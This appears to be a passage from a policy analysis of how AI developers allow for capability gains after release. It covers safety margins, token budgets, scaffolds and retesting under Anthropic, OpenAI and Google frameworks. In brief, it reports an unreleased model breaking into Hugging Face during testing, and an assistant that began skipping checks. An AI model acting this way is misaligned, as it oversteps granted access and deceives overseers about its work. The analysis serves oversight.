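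A developer can also test the model with everything a real attacker could use: a large token budget, the best public scaffolds and a version of the model without its trained refusals. This replaces part of the guesswork with measurement. It reveals abilities that a weak scaffold would hide or that need many tokens to use. However, the developer must know who the attackers are and what they have, which is least likely when the attacker is a government laboratory with unpublished data. The test also covers only what exists on the day it is run, so it misses later scaffolds and notes.

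A forecast tries to cover those later gains. If ability grows by a factor of r each year and the model stays in use for L years, the developer should allow for a total gain of

r^L

Unlike a fixed margin, a forecast therefore accounts for how long people will use the model. But it assumes that somebody has measured r and that past growth is a good guide to future growth, and neither is true yet for dangerous abilities.

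Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risks, made one of the few direct attempts at such a forecast. They tried to turn the estimates in Davidson and colleagues' survey into a trend over time. They called the results very rough and warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork, not all of it well justified. They mainly concluded that the data was insufficient and that somebody needed to run experiments.

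They wanted those experiments to show how well enhancements combine. Suppose two new techniques each improve a model as much as five times the training compute would. Together they could match 25 times the compute if they help in completely different ways, but little more than five times if they fix the same mistakes. A sixfold margin could therefore be enough or far too small. Eli and Joel also wanted to measure gains directly on tests of dangerous abilities, because the average gain on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to the gain in those abilities.

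The choice of r greatly affects how long a margin lasts. A sixfold margin would last about 53 months if gains grew 1.5-fold a year, 31 months if they doubled and 20 months if they tripled. Tripling matches the informal estimate from Anthropic mentioned earlier, which is probably too high for a frozen model, though nobody knows by how much.

Even so, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with British government guidance, recommends that companies forecast future abilities as well as test current ones. That seems right even if the forecasts are poor, since a developer that makes no forecast is in effect assuming that r is 1.

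### What happened to Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic (2023) set a numerical safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for deciding when its models need stronger safeguards. The company measured models in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra training compute. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the threshold for stronger safeguards, and promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5.

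This margin mainly allowed for growth during training, and two other rules dealt with enhancements. Under the first, a model counted as dangerous if it could reach the threshold immediately or with "post-training techniques corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". Those techniques included fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts, and Anthropic promised to use the best ones it knew of. Under the second, it promised to test every three months, even if training had stopped, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

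The 1% rule was demanding, since for a model that cost $100 million to train, it would cover enhancements costing up to $1 million. But it fits fine-tuning better than scaffolds, which may cost almost nothing to build and a lot to run. It also covered only known techniques, so the sixfold margin had to allow for any new ones.

A sixfold margin was a reasonable guess at the time, although some of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey could have used it all up on their own. Anthropic expected that the margin would usually save it from having to withdraw a model whose abilities it had underestimated.

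Anthropic soon found that it couldn't show whether its tests provided the margin. In an October 2024 review, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict such a margin with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as generating several answers and picking the best, or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low.

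A margin multiplies whatever the testers measured, so if they left out known elicitation techniques, part of the margin has to cover those techniques instead of future discoveries. If the missing techniques would have doubled the model's effective compute, a sixfold margin leaves only threefold for future discoveries.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped both the sixfold margin and the 1% rule, 13 months after the company introduced them. Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that specific methods can go out of date, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise margin. The company instead asked testers to match the effort they expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It also extended the interval for counting accumulated enhancements from three months to six, because the shorter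 interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show, before keeping a model under its existing safeguards, that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant that a group with moderate resources could use the enhancements without confidential information or a large amount of custom infrastructure. Anthropic said it left headroom in case somebody stole the model or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products in the months after testing. It gave no figure for the headroom and admitted that these later effects were very difficult to estimate.

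Anthropic's elicitation rules were more concrete. Testers had to work on versions of the model without safety training, and at minimum fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Then they had to forecast informally how much widely available techniques would improve before the next full round of tests, and how the model would score on the same tasks by then. Unless the tests and forecasts showed that the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having reached it.

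That last rule usefully puts the burden of proof on the company, but the word "surprising" leaves room for dispute. Anyone who has read AISI's results should expect a hacking agent to do much more with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the wording seems to require a test at the larger budget. Reasonable people could disagree, however, about whether a 17-point gain from a new scaffold is surprising. The definition of "widely accessible" also leaves out most of what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain, because the assets they have in mind are mostly confidential.

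Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten that February as version 3.0, sets no numerical margin. For each threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the danger is under control. For known biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A good argument would have to include gains made after release, but the policy does not say how large an allowance to make. Anthropic also treats these standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow them if competitors don't. Its firm commitments include publishing periodic reports on the risks of its models.

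The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its page on December 2. Most of the changes in this version concern the risk reports, one revises the threshold for AI that automates research, and none restores a margin.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's equivalent policy, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, testers should use the model's strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a variant that rarely refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also consider what fine-tuning could add. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people could get from the model, but the framework doesn't set a figure for how much higher the true ability might be.

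OpenAI's most serious threshold for hacking, which it calls Critical, already takes tools into account. The company's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level. This means that Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step. By that definition, a low score with a poor scaffold does not show that a model is below the threshold.

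OpenAI is now revising these rules. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The developer therefore needs to allow for its own measurement errors, even before outsiders can improve the model.

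Google DeepMind combines a margin with realistic testing. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it sets the alert level for its tests low enough to warn that a model may reach a threshold before the next round of testing. It tests the model with scaffolds and other aids to better match the systems people are likely to build. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the alert level or test more often. The 2024 version also gave testing intervals of every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

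### One decision, worked three ways

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 8 hours or more on hacking tasks. The developer tests its model with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and measures a horizon of 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the same model reaches 14 hours. The threshold is invented, though Anthropic's 2025 policy used a wide range of software tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours as an early checkpoint for research ability rather than hacking. The 2-hour and 14-hour horizons are AISI's estimates for the best current models, used here as if they came from one model.

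The small test makes the model look four times below the threshold, but the large test puts it well above. The decision depends on how the developer allows for the difference:

| Method | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small test, no allowance | 2 hours | Existing safeguards |
| Small test, threefold margin | 3 × 2 = 6 hours | Existing safeguards |
| Small test, sixfold margin | 6 × 2 = 12 hours | Stronger safeguards |
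| Test at an attacker's budget | 14 hours | Stronger safeguards |
| Small test, forecast of a doubling during the model's life | 2 × 2 = 4 hours | Existing safeguards |
| Large test, same forecast | 2 × 14 = 28 hours | Stronger safeguards |

The sixfold margin gives the right answer partly by luck. The extra tokens actually produce a sevenfold gain, which is more than the margin allows for, but the model already scored a quarter of the threshold, so multiplying by six was enough to put it over. A model that scored 1.2 hours in the small test would pass with the same margin, since 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 hours. If it also gained sevenfold from the larger budget, its actual horizon would be 8.4 hours, which is above the threshold.

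Anthropic's original margin was also in effective compute, not hours. To use it here, the developer would need to know how the horizon grows with effective compute. If the two grow in proportion, a sixfold margin allows for a horizon of 12 hours, as in the table, and the model fails. If the horizon grows only with the square root of effective compute, the margin allows for 2 × √6 ≈ 4.9 hours, and the model passes. The developer may not have measured which relationship holds.

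The developer has to estimate how much an attacker would spend. If the horizon rises smoothly between the two test results, as in the earlier example about prices, it reaches 8 hours at about 21 million tokens. At the invented price of $2 per million tokens, that costs $42 per attempt, compared with $5 for the small test and $100 for the large one. Almost anybody planning a serious attack could afford $42, so the developer should use the large test and apply stronger safeguards.

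A forecast that starts from the small test will be wrong because the gain the test missed is already available. A forecast based on ordinary users would make the same mistake. If prices fall at the rates Du estimated, someone who always spends $5 would have to wait three to five years to afford 21 million tokens. A developer planning to retire the model long before then might conclude that the danger will never arise, even though an attacker could buy that many tokens today by spending only $37 more.

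A closer case shows why testing at a high budget isn't always enough. Suppose the model had reached only 6 hours with 50 million tokens. It would be below the threshold with everything available now, but a better scaffold might take it over. The developer can combine the methods by testing at an attacker's budget, B, and then multiplying by the gain, g, that it expects from things the test could not include. The existing safeguards are enough if

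H(B) × g < T

where H(B) is the horizon at that budget and T is the threshold. With H(B) = 6 and T = 8, the developer can allow for g up to about 1.33. If new scaffolds and tools made the horizon grow by an invented 1.5-fold a year, the model would cross the threshold after about eight and a half months. The decision would be sound if the developer could test again and respond within six months, but not if it planned to leave the model alone for a year.

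It seems best for the developer to measure whatever it can and use a margin only for what is left. The value of g remains uncertain because the measured gains from scaffolds vary widely. But an error in g does less harm when the test already includes the sevenfold gain from tokens.

### Who gets the model

The necessary allowance also depends on how the developer releases the model. If it can respond quickly, it only has to allow for gains until then. If it can never take the model back, it has to allow for everything people will discover while the model is useful. With the same invented growth of 1.5-fold a year and the 8-hour threshold, the difference is large:

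| Form of release | Time before the developer can respond | Expected gain in that time | Highest safe test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1 month | 1.03 | 7.7 hours |
| Selected partners | 3 months | 1.11 | 7.2 hours |
| Hosted service | 6 months | 1.22 | 6.5 hours |
| Downloadable weights | Never, with 5 years of use | 7.6 | 1.1 hours |

The response times are invented too, and growth would probably slow over five years as people ran out of easy improvements. The table also applies the same growth rate to every form of release, although users differ in their means of improving a model.

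Developers still need to make an allowance for internal use. Employees may have tools that are less restricted than the public product, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for each stage: closed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse once outsiders have access. The one-month response time holds only if nobody steals the weights. A thief can keep improving the model for years, and the developer can't switch the stolen copy off. Anthropic gave this as a reason for tighter security in 2023, noting that it was hard to estimate how much more dangerous later enhancements might make a stolen model.

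Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a release to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company reviewed the model's behavior for 24 hours before it began using an early version internally on February 24. In testing, the model independently found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic gave access to a limited number of organizations that maintain important software, under terms that allow only cybersecurity work.

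Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Version 3.0 of the policy listed thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for hacking. A formal margin protects only against dangers that have a threshold, so the company relied instead on its own judgment about a large jump in ability.

To elicit the model's best performance on the chemical and biological tests, testers gave it tools and scaffolds, studied its failures and rewrote their prompts to address them. They used versions without safety training where refusals interfered with testing, and reported the highest score from any version on each automated test. Even so, late in its wider evaluation process, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and it did not claim to have found them all.

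Selected partners may be more trustworthy than the public, but they may also get more out of the model. For example, a company that maintains an operating system has private source code and a record of past flaws, and restricted assets like these could produce large gains. Those gains help when the partner uses the model to fix its own software, but they could also make a stolen partner account, with its notes and tools, more dangerous than an ordinary one.

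A hosted service reaches far more people, but the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can add filters, watch for misuse and limit the number of tokens per request. A token limit gives only partial protection, because an attacker can divide the work among several sessions or accounts and carry notes from one to the next. Those notes may be on the customer's computer, as with Anthropic's memory tool, where the developer can't see them. The developer can still stop serving the model, which limits how long the attacker can keep improving the system.

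Downloadable weights remove that limit. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware with as many tokens as they can pay for, and the developer can't recall it. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The fine-tuned model is no longer the same frozen model, but a release decision has to allow for it because the developer made it possible. In both the 2023 and 2025 versions of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that its tests of safeguards might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it released the weights.

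Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so there is a good case for waiting when g is uncertain. A developer could offer the model as a hosted service for a year and measure how much the best public scaffolds improve it. If the gains were small, it could then release the weights with much more confidence, and if they were large, it would have avoided a mistake it could not correct. The delay would keep researchers and companies from running and studying the model themselves for a year, but the developer could still release the weights afterward.

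### The cost of too much caution

A large margin brings expensive safeguards forward. With a sixfold margin in hours, the developer in the example would act when a model reached 8 / 6 ≈ 1.3 hours. At AISI's estimated rate for tests with small token budgets, the horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, so the margin would bring stronger safeguards forward by

log₂(6) × 4.7 ≈ 12 months

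For that year, the company would be guarding against an ability that its models did not yet have. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the company can do only 1 / 1.2 ≈ 83% as much of that work. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release. A company might accept these slowdowns for a model like Astra, but they would be hard to justify for one that would never come near the threshold.

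Caution can also harm the people it is meant to protect. The abilities that let Mythos Preview exploit software flaws also let defenders find and fix them. If a developer keeps such a model to itself to leave a wide safety margin, the flaws remain until somebody else finds them. Releasing the model to selected partners recovers part of that benefit, but small organizations left out of the release still have to wait.

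Competition gives companies another argument against wide margins. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection will set the pace. This may be a reason for a company not to delay a release when its competitors won't, but it doesn't justify testing with 2.5 million tokens when attackers can afford 50 million, because an accurate measurement is useful whatever the company then decides.

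A better objection is that developers can often apply strong safeguards without determining how close a model is to the threshold. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied its filters for that danger anyway. With those safeguards in place, it matters much less whether the right margin was three or six. This approach works for a hosted service if the safeguards are affordable and effective, but developers still need an allowance when they release downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

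The strongest argument for a numerical margin is that people can check whether a developer met it. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expects some readers to be upset that the company has moved away from "hard commitments", and points out that it could always revise its policy. The sixfold margin didn't bind Anthropic for long. But in 2024 the company could report that one set of tests had not been designed to meet it, and readers could see exactly what had gone wrong. It is much harder to hold a developer to an informal estimate. Developers could regain the advantage of a number without using one margin for everything if they published, for each threshold, the budget and scaffold they tested with and the gain they expect before the next test.

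## Testing again after release, and withdrawing a model

A developer's allowance for later gains eventually runs out, so even a model that passes a test after release needs another before long. The model with a 6-hour time horizon in the closer case above would cross the 8-hour threshold after about eight and a half months. If the developer tested it again after six months, the result would be about 7.3 hours, still below the threshold, but the developer would then have only two and a half months to prepare stronger safeguards.

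### Whether approval should expire

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez calls the "evaluate once, deploy forever" approach temporary and wants regulators to state how long test results stay valid. Barez is writing about systems whose weights change during use, and thinks a test of a frozen model stays valid until the developer's next update. Goemans and colleagues go further, suggesting that developers reassess models already in use whenever people find new ways to get more out of them. The sevenfold gain from a larger token budget is a good reason to agree with them, since it came without any update.

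Under a strict expiry rule, the developer would have to stop offering the model on a set date unless new tests had cleared it. Under a review rule, the developer would have to review the evidence by that date but could keep offering the model in the meantime. The difference matters when testing runs late. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Strict expiry could have interrupted service for three days, or pushed the company to run worse tests to meet the deadline. A review rule avoids that problem but gives a developer little reason to hurry. One compromise would be a short grace period with a lower token limit.

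Retesting a frozen model should take less work than testing a new one. The weights are the same, so the old results remain a valid baseline, and testers can concentrate on what has changed around the model. If the score rises by more than chance would explain, the cause must be in the scaffold, the tools, the budget or the notes.

### Dates and triggers

A developer can retest a model on fixed dates or when something happens that might have made the old results wrong. Outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to fixed dates, and scheduled tests catch gradual improvements that nobody noticed. But if a powerful scaffold appears the day after a test, a developer on a six-month schedule won't test the model with it for almost six months. Testing in response to events can start within days, provided that somebody notices the change and tells the people who run the tests.

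The two work better together. Let q be the share of important changes that somebody notices promptly, d the average delay before testing those, and T the interval between scheduled tests. The average delay is then

q × d + (1 − q) × T / 2

Suppose developers notice 70% of changes and test them within two weeks, and also run scheduled tests every 26 weeks. The average delay is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 13 = 5.3 weeks, compared with 13 weeks for the schedule alone. Without scheduled tests, developers would never test the other 30%.

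Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch agent benchmarks such as GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench, along with GitHub, social media and new research papers. Some other changes are easier to spot because a company makes them itself:

| Change | Who would probably notice first | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A new public scaffold | The model's developer, or a researcher who reports it | Run the scaffold on the developer's own tests of dangerous abilities |
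| A jump on an agent benchmark | The benchmark's operator | Confirm that the weights and token budget are the same as before, then tell the developer |
| A longer context window | The company that serves the model | Test abilities and refusals with the window nearly full, before launch |
| A new memory feature | The company that builds the product | Test copies with months of simulated notes, before launch |
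| A price cut | The company that sets the price | Work out how many tokens an attacker can now afford |

Developers need to interpret a jump on a benchmark. Poetiq's success on visual puzzles is weak evidence about whether its scaffold would help with hacking, but it was a good reason to try the scaffold on hacking tasks, which takes much less work than inventing a new one. If a jump came from a fine-tuned version, the developer would need to test that version's weights, which differ from the released model's.

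When a model is given a longer context window, testers should check its behavior as well as its ability, since some models refuse fewer harmful requests as the window fills up. Memory is harder to test because the product's builder may not know what its customers' notes contain. Testing with an empty memory is easiest, but after the first few weeks of use it is also the least realistic test.

Price cuts allow an unusually exact rule. If an attacker has D dollars per attempt and the developer tested with n million tokens, the test covers that attacker as long as the price per million tokens is at least

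D / n

At $2 per million tokens, $100 buys 50 million tokens, so a test with that many tokens covers an attacker with $100. If the price drops to $0.50, the same $100 buys 200 million tokens. The attacker may then do better than the test showed, because AISI found that scores on its hacking exercises were still rising at 50 million. The developer could approve the release on the condition that it tests again if the price falls below $2. It could also test with 200 million tokens at the start, so that a fourfold price cut would not require another test.

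Developers can't learn from public sources about a scaffold that criminals keep secret, or about a government laboratory's use of classified data. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers join groups that share information about threats, and work with national security authorities on tests that include restricted assets. These measures would reveal some cases, but a developer's safety case can't depend on others reporting them.

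Triggers could also set off far too many tests. Both OpenAI and Google provide for a lighter test first. Suppose 40 changes a year look worrying, and a light test takes one day of staff time while a full assessment takes 20. If the light tests lead to four full assessments, the total is 40 + 80 = 120 days, compared with 800 days for fully assessing all 40 changes.

The light tests must compare the system with the version the developer originally approved. Suppose ten successive changes each improve the time horizon by 5%, and the developer orders a full assessment only after a gain of 10%. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it will never order a full assessment. But together the changes multiply the time horizon by 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63, which would take the 6-hour model to almost 10 hours.

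### What the companies have promised

The main developers' policies differ on whether a change to a system can lead to a new assessment when the weights stay the same.

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. An improvement that appeared just after that date could therefore go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes analyses between reports, but it does so in response to new models. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

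A new memory feature for an existing model would prompt neither. The next regular report would cover the model and must include test results, but the rules on its contents don't require new tests. The 2024 policy was stricter here, since its six-month rule on accumulated enhancements could require a full assessment of a model that had not changed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with the question most directly. It applies to any significant change in how the company offers an existing model, if earlier reports on the model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. Its examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. It also covers any agent that substantially advances what AI systems can do, including one that only employees use. If it's unclear whether a change counts, an internal Safety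 Advisory Group decides. For improvements by outsiders, OpenAI promises to monitor progress in elicitation and reassess its tests "as needed", which leaves the timing open.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". Further training could undermine that case, but so could a serious incident or a riskier way of building the model into OpenAI's systems, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

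OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A frozen model always meets the first exception if "abilities" means what its weights can do with the original scaffold. But if the word means what people can now get out of the model, OpenAI has to test the model to know whether the exception applies.

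OpenAI's account of California's SB 53 covers publishing a framework, reporting assessment results and reporting critical safety incidents. It mentions no separate requirement triggered by a better scaffold or a new memory feature. OpenAI does say it may run lighter tests on any covered model when it has reason to think the risks have changed. Goemans and colleagues say the EU Code requires companies to keep monitoring models after release.

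Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties new assessments more closely to changes in the weights. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it checks after each round of post-training whether abilities have materially increased, and repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A new scaffold involves no post-training, so it wouldn't trigger this process. Google can still test more often if progress seems to be using up its safety margin, and it may revise its safety arguments based on what it learns from monitoring. Google (2026) describes launch reviews for applications as well as models, so a new product built on an old model should get some scrutiny.

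Here is how each policy would treat the two cases:

| Policy | The company changes its own product, with the same weights | Outsiders publish a better scaffold | Regular reviews of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Covered in the next Risk Report | Covered in the next Risk Report, if relevant | Every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New assessment if earlier reports no longer apply | Reassessment "as needed" | No fixed interval |
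| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | New assessment if the change undermines the case for accepting the risks | Lighter test possible | Every 6 months, with exceptions |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | No automatic assessment, though applications get launch reviews | More frequent tests possible | No fixed interval |

In the running example, if the coding assistant's developer followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it would have to ask in February whether memory was a significant new feature. Under Google's rules on new versions, neither the memory nor the scaffold rebuilt in April would require a new assessment. Under Anthropic's rules, the developer would cover both in a report by about the autumn at the latest.

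In nearly every case, the company itself decides whether a change is large enough to matter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Anthropic goes somewhat further by requiring an outside organization to review a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also ask for a review. Outside reviewers see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can object if a report relies on out-of-date tests, but they get involved only once there is a report to review.

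OpenAI already has part of a more exact system. When it accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. If developers published such conditions and defined them by a specific token price, benchmark score or type of memory, outsiders could tell when a new test was due without waiting for the developer to announce it.

### Who is in a position to act

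The model's developer is usually best able to test it, because the developer has the staff, the versions without trained refusals and the earlier test results. On a hosted service, the developer also sees the requests, though not always the scaffold that sends them or the notes a customer keeps elsewhere.

Goemans and colleagues argue that if a product can do much more than its underlying model, as a third-party coding agent might, its builder should take at least some responsibility for managing the risk. The builder could test the product and add its own safeguards. Most builders would have no such duty, because products like language-learning apps and customer service agents don't advance AI capabilities in any dangerous direction.

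It is hard to identify the few systems that matter among a very large number. A builder may have to test its system for dangerous abilities just to learn whether those tests are needed, and a small company is unlikely to have experts on biological weapons. Goemans and colleagues suggest that model developers help by publishing what their tests covered and where they fell short. Developers could also offer to run the tests themselves on systems that score unusually well on public benchmarks.

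Legal responsibility is harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The agent caused the change but knows the least about preventing it, while the developer, who knows the most, no longer controls what the model learns.

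Wilf-Townsend mainly discusses models that change their own weights, but stored notes could produce the same dispute. If the insurance product had a frozen model, the company that adapted the model would have chosen what the memory stores and when the system retrieves it. That is a fairly strong reason to hold the company responsible for testing the memory, even if the agent's remarks supplied the content. Wilf-Townsend thinks there is also a strong argument for holding users liable when they deliberately use a model for illegal purposes. But the threat of a lawsuit may not deter users who are hard to identify or can't pay damages.

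Many of these systems run on computers rented from cloud providers. Goemans and colleagues consider three measures these providers could take: verifying who their customers are, scanning a selected part of the work for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns in how much computation customers use. The last seems weak on its own, because the attacker in the earlier example needed only $42 per attempt. No cloud provider could investigate every customer who spends that much, and a large software project can easily spend as much for harmless reasons.

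Goemans and colleagues therefore favor combining signals. A provider might look at a verified customer's records only if a filter finds possible work on a pathogen, the customer's computation rises sharply at the same time, and neither fits what the provider knows about the customer's legitimate work. Even this raises problems of privacy law, contracts and cost. If customers rent bare hardware and run the model themselves, the provider might need new techniques to inspect the work without exposing confidential data.

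Governments can require tests, and they have some of the secret information that a realistic test would need. But whether a law covers a model often depends on how much computation went into training it. Wilf-Townsend notes that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 both contain such rules. Training computation is fixed once training ends, so a model just below the threshold stays below it however much the systems around it improve. A rule based on measured abilities would avoid this problem, but someone would have to keep measuring them.

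Some researchers would regulate the organizations instead of their models. In the version Goemans and colleagues describe, a company might need an internal rule requiring extra review of any product with extended reasoning or a new scaffold. A stricter version would require certain companies to register or get authorization. These rules cover product changes that a model-based law misses. They do little about downloadable weights, though, and licensing could protect established companies from competition. Wilf-Townsend adds that rules about a developer's conduct are somewhat less effective when someone else makes the important changes after release.

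Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that all of this is premature. Companies might turn organizational rules into paperwork, the builders are too numerous and varied to supervise, and cloud monitoring may be illegal or unaffordable. Spreading effort across so many approaches could also mean that none works well. They reply that they aren't proposing to do everything at once, and that waiting until pre-release tests fail would leave governments unprepared. That justifies doing the research now, but it doesn't show that any particular duty would be worth imposing. Retesting models with the best public scaffolds is the strongest candidate for a first step, because developers can do it without new laws or access to customers' data.

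### Limits on drift, and logs of what changed

Barez proposes drift bounds and update logs, among other responses, for systems whose weights change. A drift bound limits how far a system may move from the version that testers evaluated, and exceeding it would trigger a new evaluation. An update log records what the system learned during use, so that investigators can later trace how its behavior changed. Barez describes neither as fully developed.

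For a frozen model, the change in the weights is always zero, so a useful limit has to apply to what the whole system does. Let b₀ be a test result at approval and b(t) the result after t tasks. The developer retests fully when

|b(t) − b₀| > δ

where δ is the largest change it will accept. The earlier history of simulated work shows why testers should check each result separately. After 600 tasks, the assistant's bug-fixing had changed by 8 points and its rate of skipped checks by 29, so a limit of 10 points on both would have caught the skipped checks and ignored the gain in skill.

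Small tests would cause many false alarms. Suppose an assistant's true success rate stays at 40%, and testers measure it twice with separate sets of 50 tasks. The difference between the two results has a standard error of about 9.8 points, so it exceeds 10 points about 31% of the time by chance. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and a difference above 10 points is very unlikely.

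Logs should be more useful for tracing problems to notes than to changes in weights. A person can read a note and see which conversation led to it. Testers who have kept the scaffold and the notes can also rebuild the system as it was on any day, because the model stays the same. Suppose an assistant has written 1,200 notes and started skipping checks. If one note is responsible and its effect persists as later notes arrive, testers can load the first 600, see whether the problem appears, and keep halving the range. They need about 11 rounds of tests to find the note, since log₂(1,200) ≈ 10.2. The search takes longer if several notes cause the problem together.

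A complete log would also record the version of the weights, the scaffold, the tools and the token limit, so that a lower score could be traced to an engineer's change as well as to a note. Such a log could expose private information, because notes about a customer's work can contain trade secrets or medical details, and Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring every user's copy would raise serious concerns. Customers could keep the logs themselves and hand them over only after an incident, but the developer would then learn about drift later, and only from customers who had kept good records.

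Barez also suggests separating the parts of a system that learn from the parts that keep it safe. A frozen model with external memory already partly does this, because its notes can't change the weights behind its trained refusals. But notes can still affect whether the model refuses, as happened with the coding agent that summarized its own strategies. A separate filter that doesn't take the notes as input would separate learning from safety more fully.

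### When a retest fails

If a model crosses a threshold after release, the developer can first try to remove whatever produced the gain. Under the power law used earlier, limiting each attempt to 10 million tokens would cut the time horizon from 14 hours to about 4.9 hours. The developer could also switch off a tool or clear the memory.

A developer can easily apply these measures to its own products, but they are much less effective against an outsider's scaffold, which may run on the outsider's computer, with its own tools and notes, and send the model one request at a time. To stop such a scaffold, the developer has to filter requests, restrict who can use the model, or withdraw the model.

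Restricting access to a model instead of withdrawing it keeps some of its benefits. A developer could require identification for requests about software flaws, or limit the full model to companies that maintain important software, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview from the start. Restricting access after release is harder because customers have already built products on the model. Some of them will be defending software against attacks, and they would lose a useful tool just as a dangerous scaffold starts to spread.

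The best-documented restriction on tools is one OpenAI imposed in summer 2026, although it applied inside the company. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. The company reported great cost and delays, and in August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold. It also introduced a rule for its new monitoring that the teams on call should pause the activity if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false.

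The restriction took away the tools without changing the weights, so a developer might respond the same way after retesting a frozen model. It took weeks, even though the company controlled every computer involved. A developer that had to restrict thousands of customers' products would probably need longer, unless it had prepared.

Withdrawing a model can be much faster when an earlier version is available. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users too readily. Three days later, it began to restore the previous version. The update had changed the weights, so restoring the old ones solved the problem. Restoring old weights may not help if the problem comes from a public scaffold or a user's notes, because the previous model may be just as capable with the same scaffold, and the notes will still be there.

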